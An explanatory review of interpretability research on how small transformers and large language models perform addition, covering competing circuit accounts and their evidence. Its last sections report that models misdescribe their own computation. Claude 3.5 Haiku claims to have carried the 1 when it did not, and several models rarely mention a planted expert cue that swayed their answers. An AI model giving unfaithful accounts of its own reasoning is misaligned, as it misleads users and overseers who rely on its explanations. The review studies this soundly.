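Here *c*⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer, because *c*⁻¹ then undoes the combined effect of *a* and *b*. For clock addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the algorithm is the same as the rotation method.

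The evidence looked good. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Using only that part of the logits reduced the test loss by 70%, and ablating the rest did not hurt performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to most neurons took only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponded to a coset, such as the set of all 24 reorderings that put object 5 in first place. In their account, a neuron adds one number that depends on *a* and another that depends on *b*, and the two cancel exactly when the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset. If they don't cancel, the network can rule that coset out. With 25 combinations of object and position, it can identify any of the 120 reorderings by elimination.

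Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also proved that counting the cosets that *ab* and *c* share can produce the same correlation with the trace, so most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted both accounts. To test between the two, Stander and colleagues replaced each neuron's nonlinear function with the absolute value. The original function discards negative results, so this change should help if neurons only need to signal whether two numbers cancel. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which does not follow from the matrix account.

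In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) report that both teams had missed that the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. Many different reorderings send a given vector to the same place, which is why the neurons respond to cosets. This also explains an older puzzle, why networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The more common family can work with five vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

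Wu and colleagues then repeated the coset experiments on a network that they knew the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. These interventions could have refuted the account, but passing them supported it only weakly. Compact proofs distinguished the coset account from Wu and colleagues' own more clearly. Using their own account, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, in about a third of the time that brute force takes. The bound was 0% for about half the networks, but they found that many of these networks departed from the account in identifiable ways. Proofs based on cosets alone gave a bound of 0% for every network, though Wu and colleagues accept that their translation of the coset account into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

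### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one procedure based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows a number to be recovered from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the number is 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it is 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number in the range is on both lists.

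Each of these lists is a coset. A prime such as 59 or 113 has no smaller divisors except 1 to produce such lists, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. Each frequency narrows down the candidates, and the right answer is the one that scores highly at all of them. In the earlier example of 50 + 80, the scores for 17 and 25 were nearly equal at frequency 14, but frequency 35 ruled out 25.

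McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable gap between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions on the clock. The trained networks followed this pattern closely. The team also replaced the neurons with simple waves in networks with up to four layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% under a wide range of training conditions, though transformers needed more complicated formulas after the first layer. When the clock had 66 positions, which allows exact cosets, the networks tended to use them.

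This is good evidence that the networks have something in common. But the abstract procedure fits so many networks partly because it leaves out how each one combines its waves, which was the subject of the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare the procedure to a search algorithm that two programmers implement with different data structures. They tested only clock addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for reorderings, so the claim that the procedure applies to all groups remains a conjecture.

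### When many algorithms fit

In these disputes, a better test or a closer look could favour one account over another. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests reliably rule out all but one explanation. They applied to explanations the statistical concept of identifiability, which means that the data can determine a quantity's value.

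Researchers used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that could compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They found 85, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each in terms of simple logical steps. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. To test a match, they used activation patching and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations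 in the circuit search rose from 38 to about 910,000.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two different places counts as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. This suggests that more complex behaviour can reduce the number of explanations that fit, and modular addition is much more complex than XOR. Nanda and colleagues also tested what happened when they removed the parts of the network that their explanation identified, while in the XOR search a circuit only had to work on its own.

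Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one explanation in their networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example where simplicity can't decide between two explanations because they are equally simple mirror images of each other. It also argues that even if a network really does implement one particular algorithm, as realists hold, researchers can't claim to have found it until the evidence rules out the others.

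The tests also depend on what counts as a match between an algorithm and a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that most work of this kind assumes that networks store information along straight lines in their activations, although the theory doesn't require it. Allowing more complicated encodings gives each candidate algorithm more ways to fit the network.

One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could instead judge an explanation by whether it helps them predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This approach is reasonable for many practical purposes, but researchers who adopt it can no longer claim to have found the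 procedure that the network uses.

### Which parts of the account are secure

How sure researchers can be about the algorithm for modular addition depends on how detailed the claim is. There is no serious doubt that Nanda and colleagues' network adds correctly, because anyone can check every pair of numbers. It is almost as certain that the network represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies and scores each answer by how well it lines up with *a* + *b* on the corresponding circles. The network fails without those waves, so any other explanation would have to include them.

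Evidence that one network uses circles doesn't automatically extend to others, so researchers have to test each new network. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for circular embeddings, and some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

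Researchers are less certain how the layers combine the two inputs, and their descriptions of this step have changed the most since 2023. Whether to call the method Fourier multiplication, matrix multiplication or an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is partly a matter of vocabulary, since the same network can fit more than one of these descriptions. The abstract account helps researchers compare networks of different designs, but only the more detailed Pizza account predicts that a network will be least confident about pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle.

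## How large language models add

Unlike the small networks, large language models learn to add while learning to predict text. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, works out 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the tracing method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Haiku on many tasks, including addition.

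### A readable stand-in for the model

Because many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers with features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream *x* at one layer and has the activation

*a*ᵢ = JumpReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x*)

where *e*ᵢ is a list of learned weights and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. The feature then contributes to the imitated MLP output at its own layer and at every later one:

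MLP output at layer *L* ≈ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *d*ᵢ(*L*)

The sum covers the features at layer *L* and earlier, and *d*ᵢ(*L*) is the vector that feature *i* writes at layer *L*. Training penalises errors in the imitation and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at any one token.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In a smaller 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. So Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors and copy the attention patterns from the original model's run for each prompt they study. On that prompt, the corrected model's outputs match the original's exactly.

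They then draw an attribution graph, which shows what affected what during the run. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the transcoder's errors and the likely outputs. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

*A* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

which is the activation of *s* times the weight connecting it to *t*. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes about nine tenths of the nodes, at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

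### The circuit for 36 + 59

Researchers can test every case of addition within a chosen range, which they can't do for most tasks. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. An operand plot shows one feature's activations on a square grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature that responds when the second number is close to 59 produces a stripe. A feature for totals near 92 produces a diagonal band, because pairs with the same total lie along a diagonal. A feature that responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 produces dots spaced ten apart.

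The researchers used these plots to correct some wrong guesses. From examples of ordinary text, they had thought the feature for 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5.

In the attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=", Haiku works out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel:

| Step | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Adding something near 57 | Adding something that ends in 9 |
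| Look up the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Features for sums ending in 95 combine the two results, and the model outputs 95. Ameisen and colleagues also show a third path, with precision between that of the other two. The labels are approximate, so "near 92" means a range of totals.

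The combination works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95. Nothing in this circuit corresponds to carrying a 1. The estimate already includes the ten that a child would carry.

Haiku looks up 6 + 9 much as people do, from a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs this intermediate step. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Suppose a feature tried to detect sums of 5 directly. Its inputs would have to satisfy

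input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for both sums on the left, at least one on the right must also be positive, so the feature would respond to a total of 4 or 6 as well. Features for particular pairs avoid this problem, and a later feature can collect all the pairs that give the same result.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98, as one would expect if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91, so this reasoning doesn't reliably predict the new digit. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted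 the estimate and left the last digit alone. The experiments are therefore good evidence that Haiku has two separable paths, but weaker evidence about exactly what each feature contributes.

### The same lookup in a journal citation

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in text without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where one period began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The model predicted that the period would end at minute 45, the sum of 6 and 39.

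The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. The attribution graph contained five features from the simple sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup for 6 and 9 with the lookup for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than another sum would have been, because the feature had the predicted effect in a very different setting from the one where they had identified it. How the model recognises that a citation calls for addition is still unknown.

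Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step in a longer calculation. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the output towards 9, but other features detect the multiplication, and the model correctly continues with 27.

Lindsey and colleagues found the same addition features when they asked Haiku to add 36 and 59 in a chat, although Haiku then said that it had carried the 1.

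### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given. For 36 + 59, it can show that information about both numbers reached the equals sign, but not why the attention heads copied it there. This limitation matters more in other tasks. When Haiku picked 1945 from a list of possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to features marking the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified that option. Later tools partly address this limitation. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

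The transcoder is also an imperfect imitation. Its reconstruction error for Haiku is 21.7%, and nobody can interpret the nodes that stand for these errors. Even a perfect imitation might reach the same outputs by different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its stand-in, the effects were similar one layer later but grew further apart over later layers. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to how the older model GPT-2 compares numbers. It recovered interesting structure but also found hints that the transcoder divides up the computation differently from GPT-2 itself. A second network may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary MLP neurons can describe a circuit as compactly as a widely used type of learned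 feature, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons.

Finally, each graph covers one prompt, and the published examples come from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight. This is less of a problem for addition than for most of the other examples, because Ameisen and colleagues also examined the fixed weights between features active across the 10,000 sums. They found the same arrangement, with features for single numbers feeding lookup features, which feed features for the sum.

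### Numbers on a helix

Other researchers started from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three open models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In each model, the activations for a number *a* fit a formula with nine terms. One is *a* itself, and the others are

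cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair places the number on a circle that repeats every *T* numbers. As *a* increases, the point goes round the circle while also moving along a straight line, which traces out a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Here four circles share one line. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, as in the small transformer, but with periods suited to decimal numbers. In fractions of a turn, 36 + 59 looks like this:

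| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, without full turns | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation for that number with the helix for the right one, and measured how much the logit for the right answer rose. At the most effective layer, it rose by 7.21. Patching in the complete original activation raised it by 8.34, and a formula made of nine powers of *a* instead of waves raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any set of activations.

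They then traced the helix through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into an answer. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts when only 1% of the neurons worked normally and the rest were held at their average values.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for *a* and *b* in the input and a helix for *a* + *b* in the output, but could not isolate the step between them. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities behind the Clock, but the same input and output would also fit the Pizza. They acknowledge that the model may combine the Clock with other methods, particularly in Llama, where the helix for the sum accounted for less of the effect.

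The patching matters because *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports such waves even in classical word embeddings, an older technique that only assigns each word a vector. The waves also persisted when the researchers altered the training data in ways that made a number's remainder harder to read from its representation.

### A bag of heuristics

A third group, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models have no single method for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division prompts.

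Activation patching identified the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards produce the answer. When everything outside this circuit was held at its average activation, the score for the right answer was 96% of the way from its level with the whole model held at average to its level in the intact model. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer.

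Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. In the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. No single rule is precise enough to give the answer, but many of them raise the logit of 158, so it ends up highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when a neuron's strongest responses overlapped enough with the cases the rule covers.

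If the account is right, removing a rule should mainly affect the problems it applies to. Accuracy on those problems did fall more than on others, dropping an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. The other rules apparently made up for much of the loss. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply.

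The account also helps to explain the model's mistakes. The problems it got wrong were covered by slightly more rules than the ones it got right, but the neurons together gave the right answer a smaller boost. This difference in boost was slight, so it may not be the whole explanation.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, whereas in the small transformer rotation had replaced memorisation. At every stage the researchers examined, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

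### Where the accounts agree and conflict

All three accounts describe several calculations running in parallel, some for the size of the answer and others for its remainder. In all three, attention gathers the numbers in one place and the MLP layers do most of the adding. None describes the model working through the columns from right to left.

The accounts also overlap in their details. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as part of a wave with period 10. It also resembles a feature on the last-digit path that Ameisen and colleagues describe. But Ameisen and colleagues also found important features for sums that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and a few waves can't account for these.

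The main disagreement is over whether one rule explains how the parts fit together. Kantamneni and Tegmark say rotation does, while Nikankin and colleagues consider wave patterns only a partial view of a collection of unrelated heuristics. Differences between models can't explain the disagreement, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that both descriptions can apply to the same neurons. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places round it. When the researchers patched activations from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14.

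The model relies on the same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP layer, for sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons, for example, track whether the answer is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to numbers next to the right answer. Each neuron follows a simple rule, as Nikankin and colleagues would expect, and together the neurons rotate a point to the right position, as Kantamneni and Tegmark would expect.

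Feucht and colleagues also suggest how the model might multiply waves, the step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. Llama's MLP neurons multiply two weighted sums of their inputs. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with the first sum and the other number with the second, so multiplying the sums combines the two numbers. But in plain addition, every neuron reads both numbers with both sums, so the exact calculation there remains unclear.

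### Newer models and longer numbers

Adding longer numbers involves a difficulty that is not apparent in two-digit sums. The models discussed so far treat a short number as one token and produce the answer in one step. Many newer models write numbers one digit at a time from left to right, so they must determine whether the columns to the right will produce a carry before writing those digits.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

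Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the total of the column immediately to the right, *r*₂ the total of the next one, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, and adding the carry makes the digit 6. The full answer is 651.

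A small error in estimating 1.51 doesn't change the result. But if Φ is 0.98 and the model estimates it as 1.02, the model adds a carry it shouldn't and writes a digit that is one too high. Wen and colleagues therefore predicted that errors would cluster where Φ is close to a whole number, and they did. A curve based on random errors of about 0.05 in the estimate explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

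They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read quantities from the model's final layer. The model wrote 86.3% of digits correctly. When the researchers combined the column total read by a probe with the true carry, 96.0% of the resulting digits were correct, which suggests that the model's errors come mainly from the carry. Wen and colleagues also pushed activations towards a higher carry and saw the output digit increase. This suggests that the model uses the carry information, which probes alone can't show because they can find information that a model doesn't use. The researchers have not traced the circuit that estimates the carry. Like Haiku, the model seems to represent a fairly exact digit alongside an approximate quantity, but here the approximation is often not accurate enough.

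Small transformers trained only on arithmetic can do better than large language models. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) found that they can learn and combine several precise algorithms for addition and subtraction. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small network trained on multiplication represented the carry explicitly when numbers were written with spaces between digits. The paper suggests that large language models lack a systematic carry because their training data did not require them to learn one.

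The evidence about language models comes from a narrow range of systems:

| Study | Models | Addition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues; Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Two numbers, each a single token |
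| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Two numbers from 1 to 100, plus months, weekdays and hours |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mainly three ten-digit numbers |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the open ones have 8 billion parameters or fewer. None of the studies shows how a leading model of 2026 adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of other sizes, or models that divide numbers into tokens differently, may use different methods.

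### Whether to call it an algorithm

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into work that found algorithms in language models and work that found heuristics. The two groups disagree partly over what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues mean a robust algorithm such as column addition, which works for numbers of any length. By that standard, nobody has found an algorithm for addition in a general-purpose language model. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and Qwen3-4B makes more errors when a column total is close to producing a carry.

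"Algorithm" can also mean a definite procedure that gives the right answers within a limited range. The Haiku circuit comes much closer to that standard. If the last digit is right and the estimate of size is close enough, together they give the correct sum of any two numbers below 100. It doesn't matter that some steps are memorised rules, since column addition also relies on a memorised table.

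Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, in which each rule adds its support separately. Ameisen and colleagues found that some rules depend on the results of others, and suggest "graph of heuristics" as a better name. They still see several partial results that come together only in the last layers, rather than a "coherent procedural program". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly warns that a singular label suggests one self-contained mechanism where researchers have found several interacting ones.

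Haiku's method for two-digit sums can therefore fairly be called an algorithm, as long as the word refers to the whole arrangement of paths and implies nothing about longer numbers. The word fits the bag of heuristics less well, because the answer depends on the strength of each rule as well as on which rules apply. To predict when such a model will get 226 − 68 wrong, a researcher needs to know how much each neuron adds to the scores of 158 and the competing answers.

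## What models say when asked how they did it

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, Haiku replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1" and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, and every step is correct. But Haiku had computed 95 through the same two parallel paths it used when given the sum alone, so the chat format had not switched it to column addition.

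The researchers wondered whether the model could describe its own method and concluded, "Apparently not!" They did not go through the model's reply step by step, so the comparison below is an interpretation of their graph, not one of their findings.

| Part of the reply | Closest match in the circuit | How close |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 | Close, but the feature leads to "ends in 5", not to a total of 15 |
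| Carried the 1 | None | The estimate of the total already includes the extra ten |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 | Poor, because this feature responds to the size of whole numbers, not to their tens digits |
| 95 | Features for sums ending in 95 | Exact |

The reply also leaves out the estimate of size, which Haiku needs to distinguish 95 from 85. It is accurate about 6 + 9, the step where Haiku's method happens to resemble column addition. Anyone who guessed that Haiku used column addition would also have mentioned 6 + 9, so this match is weak evidence that Haiku has any access to its own procedure.

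Ameisen and colleagues' interventions don't rule out a carry somewhere the graph doesn't cover, such as in its error nodes. Haiku answered 98 when they reversed the "ends in 6" features, but that would fit column addition too, because 9 + 9 produces a carry just as 6 + 9 does. Replacing the lookup for 6 + 9 with one for 6 + 0, which produces no carry, would be more informative. Column addition would then give 86. If Haiku instead estimates the total separately and places it between 88 and 97, it should answer 96.

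### Two defences of the reply

Haiku may have been justifying its answer rather than describing how it reached it. People often ask "how did you get that?" because they want working they can check, and a pupil who saw the answer at once might still write out the columns. The reply is hard to fault as a justification, but it is worded as an account of past events, so it would mislead a user who wanted to know what the model did. If it was only a justification, it wasn't a false report, but it also isn't evidence about the procedure. Researchers could test this interpretation by asking Haiku separately how to check that 95 is right and what computation produced it. If Haiku described column addition both times, the ambiguity of the original question would not explain the reply.

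The reply might also be true at a coarser level of description. A programmer can truthfully say that a program sorts a list without mentioning how it moves data in memory. Similarly, any system that adds two-digit numbers correctly has to give a higher tens digit when the units add up to ten or more, and one could call that carrying. But this is equally true of someone counting on their fingers. For the reply to describe Haiku's procedure in particular, Haiku would need an internal quantity that represents the carry, and changing that quantity would have to change the tens digit but not the units digit.

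Researchers have looked for a carry in other models, with mixed results. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test that moves activations between runs of a Llama model on different sums. A carry seemed to appear in the middle layers, but the test failed completely on random pairs of sums, where the output was independent of the carry. *Addition in Four Movements* reports that probes could read the carries in three-digit sums with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19 of a Llama model, though that doesn't show that the model uses them.

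*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found the same gap between reading and using in the open model Olmo-3-7B, tested on sums of up to six digits. Probes could read the carries in this model too. Dalton then took 64 pairs of problems that differed in one carry and tried to transfer the carry from one problem to the other. Activation patching never produced the answer that the transferred carry should have given. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced that answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model. The carry may be spread across many parts of the network, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

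Other evidence fits the reply better. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions, and column addition also handles each position separately. When Wen and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B's activations towards a higher carry, the model wrote a higher digit. So "I carried the 1" might be roughly true of one model and false of another, and a user could not tell which from the sentence alone.

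### What a larger comparison would need

The exchange about 36 + 59 is one conversation with one model. No larger study appears to have compared the arithmetic methods models describe with circuits recovered from the same models, although some studies have covered parts of the problem.

To study which method of multiplying is most natural for a model, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, wrote short descriptions of three methods: working column by column, splitting a number into parts such as 40 + 7, and rounding before correcting the result. They then measured the probability two Qwen models assigned to each description as a continuation of a given problem. The models favoured splitting, whether the problem came as text or as an image. This shows only which description the models predict will come next. Balter and colleagues did not trace how the models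 multiply, so they could not compare the favoured description with the method the models use.

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for selected words in each sentence of a model's written reasoning. They turned the circuits and the sentences into two graphs and measured the distance between them. A large distance suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful, but the score doesn't identify the method the model used. It could not show, for example, that a model had described carrying digits in an addition problem while computing the sum along two parallel paths.

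A direct test would need many sums, several models, and a circuit for each that had held up under interventions such as the swap to 6 + 0. Researchers would ask each model to describe its method freely and also to choose it from a list, since a model might pick out a method that it would never describe unprompted. The test would have to include cases where the true methods differ, because otherwise a model that always described column addition could score well by luck.

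Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, offers a template for the controls. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 78,000 measurements, none of the models did better than chance. The design has three safeguards that would carry over to arithmetic:

- Sham runs, in which nothing is altered, catch a model that always reports a change.
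- Random alterations that disrupt the output equally catch a model that notices damage without noticing what kind. Ferrara achieved a proper match for only one of the eight models.
- An observer that sees only the text shows how much anyone could guess from outside.

In an arithmetic version of the test, researchers might disable Haiku's estimate of the answer's size in some runs and check whether its description of its method changed. The observer would see the addition problem and the answer, and guess the method. If the observer's guesses were as accurate as Haiku's descriptions, the descriptions would not be evidence that Haiku has privileged access to its own computation.

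### A cause that explanations rarely mention

Researchers can test a model's explanations without recovering a circuit by planting a cause of the answer themselves. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, did this with 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each model answered every question with and without a cue, a sentence before the question saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was a particular option. That option was always wrong. In a separate turn, the model then had to complete a sentence explaining why it had chosen the option the expert named.

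| Model | Rise in choosing the named option | Explanations that credit the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 | At most 1.8% |

Counting errors do not explain the low rates. Eftekharizadeh read every explanation flagged by the automatic detector, then searched the rest of the 8,464 explanations and found only eight genuine mentions that it had missed. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when it had not followed the cue (16.7%) than when it had (3.12%). In the first case, the prompt asked it to defend an option it had not picked, and some of these explanations disagreed with the expert.

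These are small models, but larger ones have similar trouble. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer and asked them to end by naming any information they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion but rarely otherwise. Nine of the eleven models named influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named them in 71% of cases, but it also named 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so what it names is weak evidence of what influenced it.

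The expert's opinion can influence a model's explanation even if the model never mentions the expert. For example, it might affect which arguments the model gives for the option, while the text discusses only those arguments. The model could write the same explanation word for word whether or not it used the opinion, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models.

One experiment copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the prediction for the explanation's first word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever option they encoded, so it is little evidence that the explanation uses what the model computed when answering.

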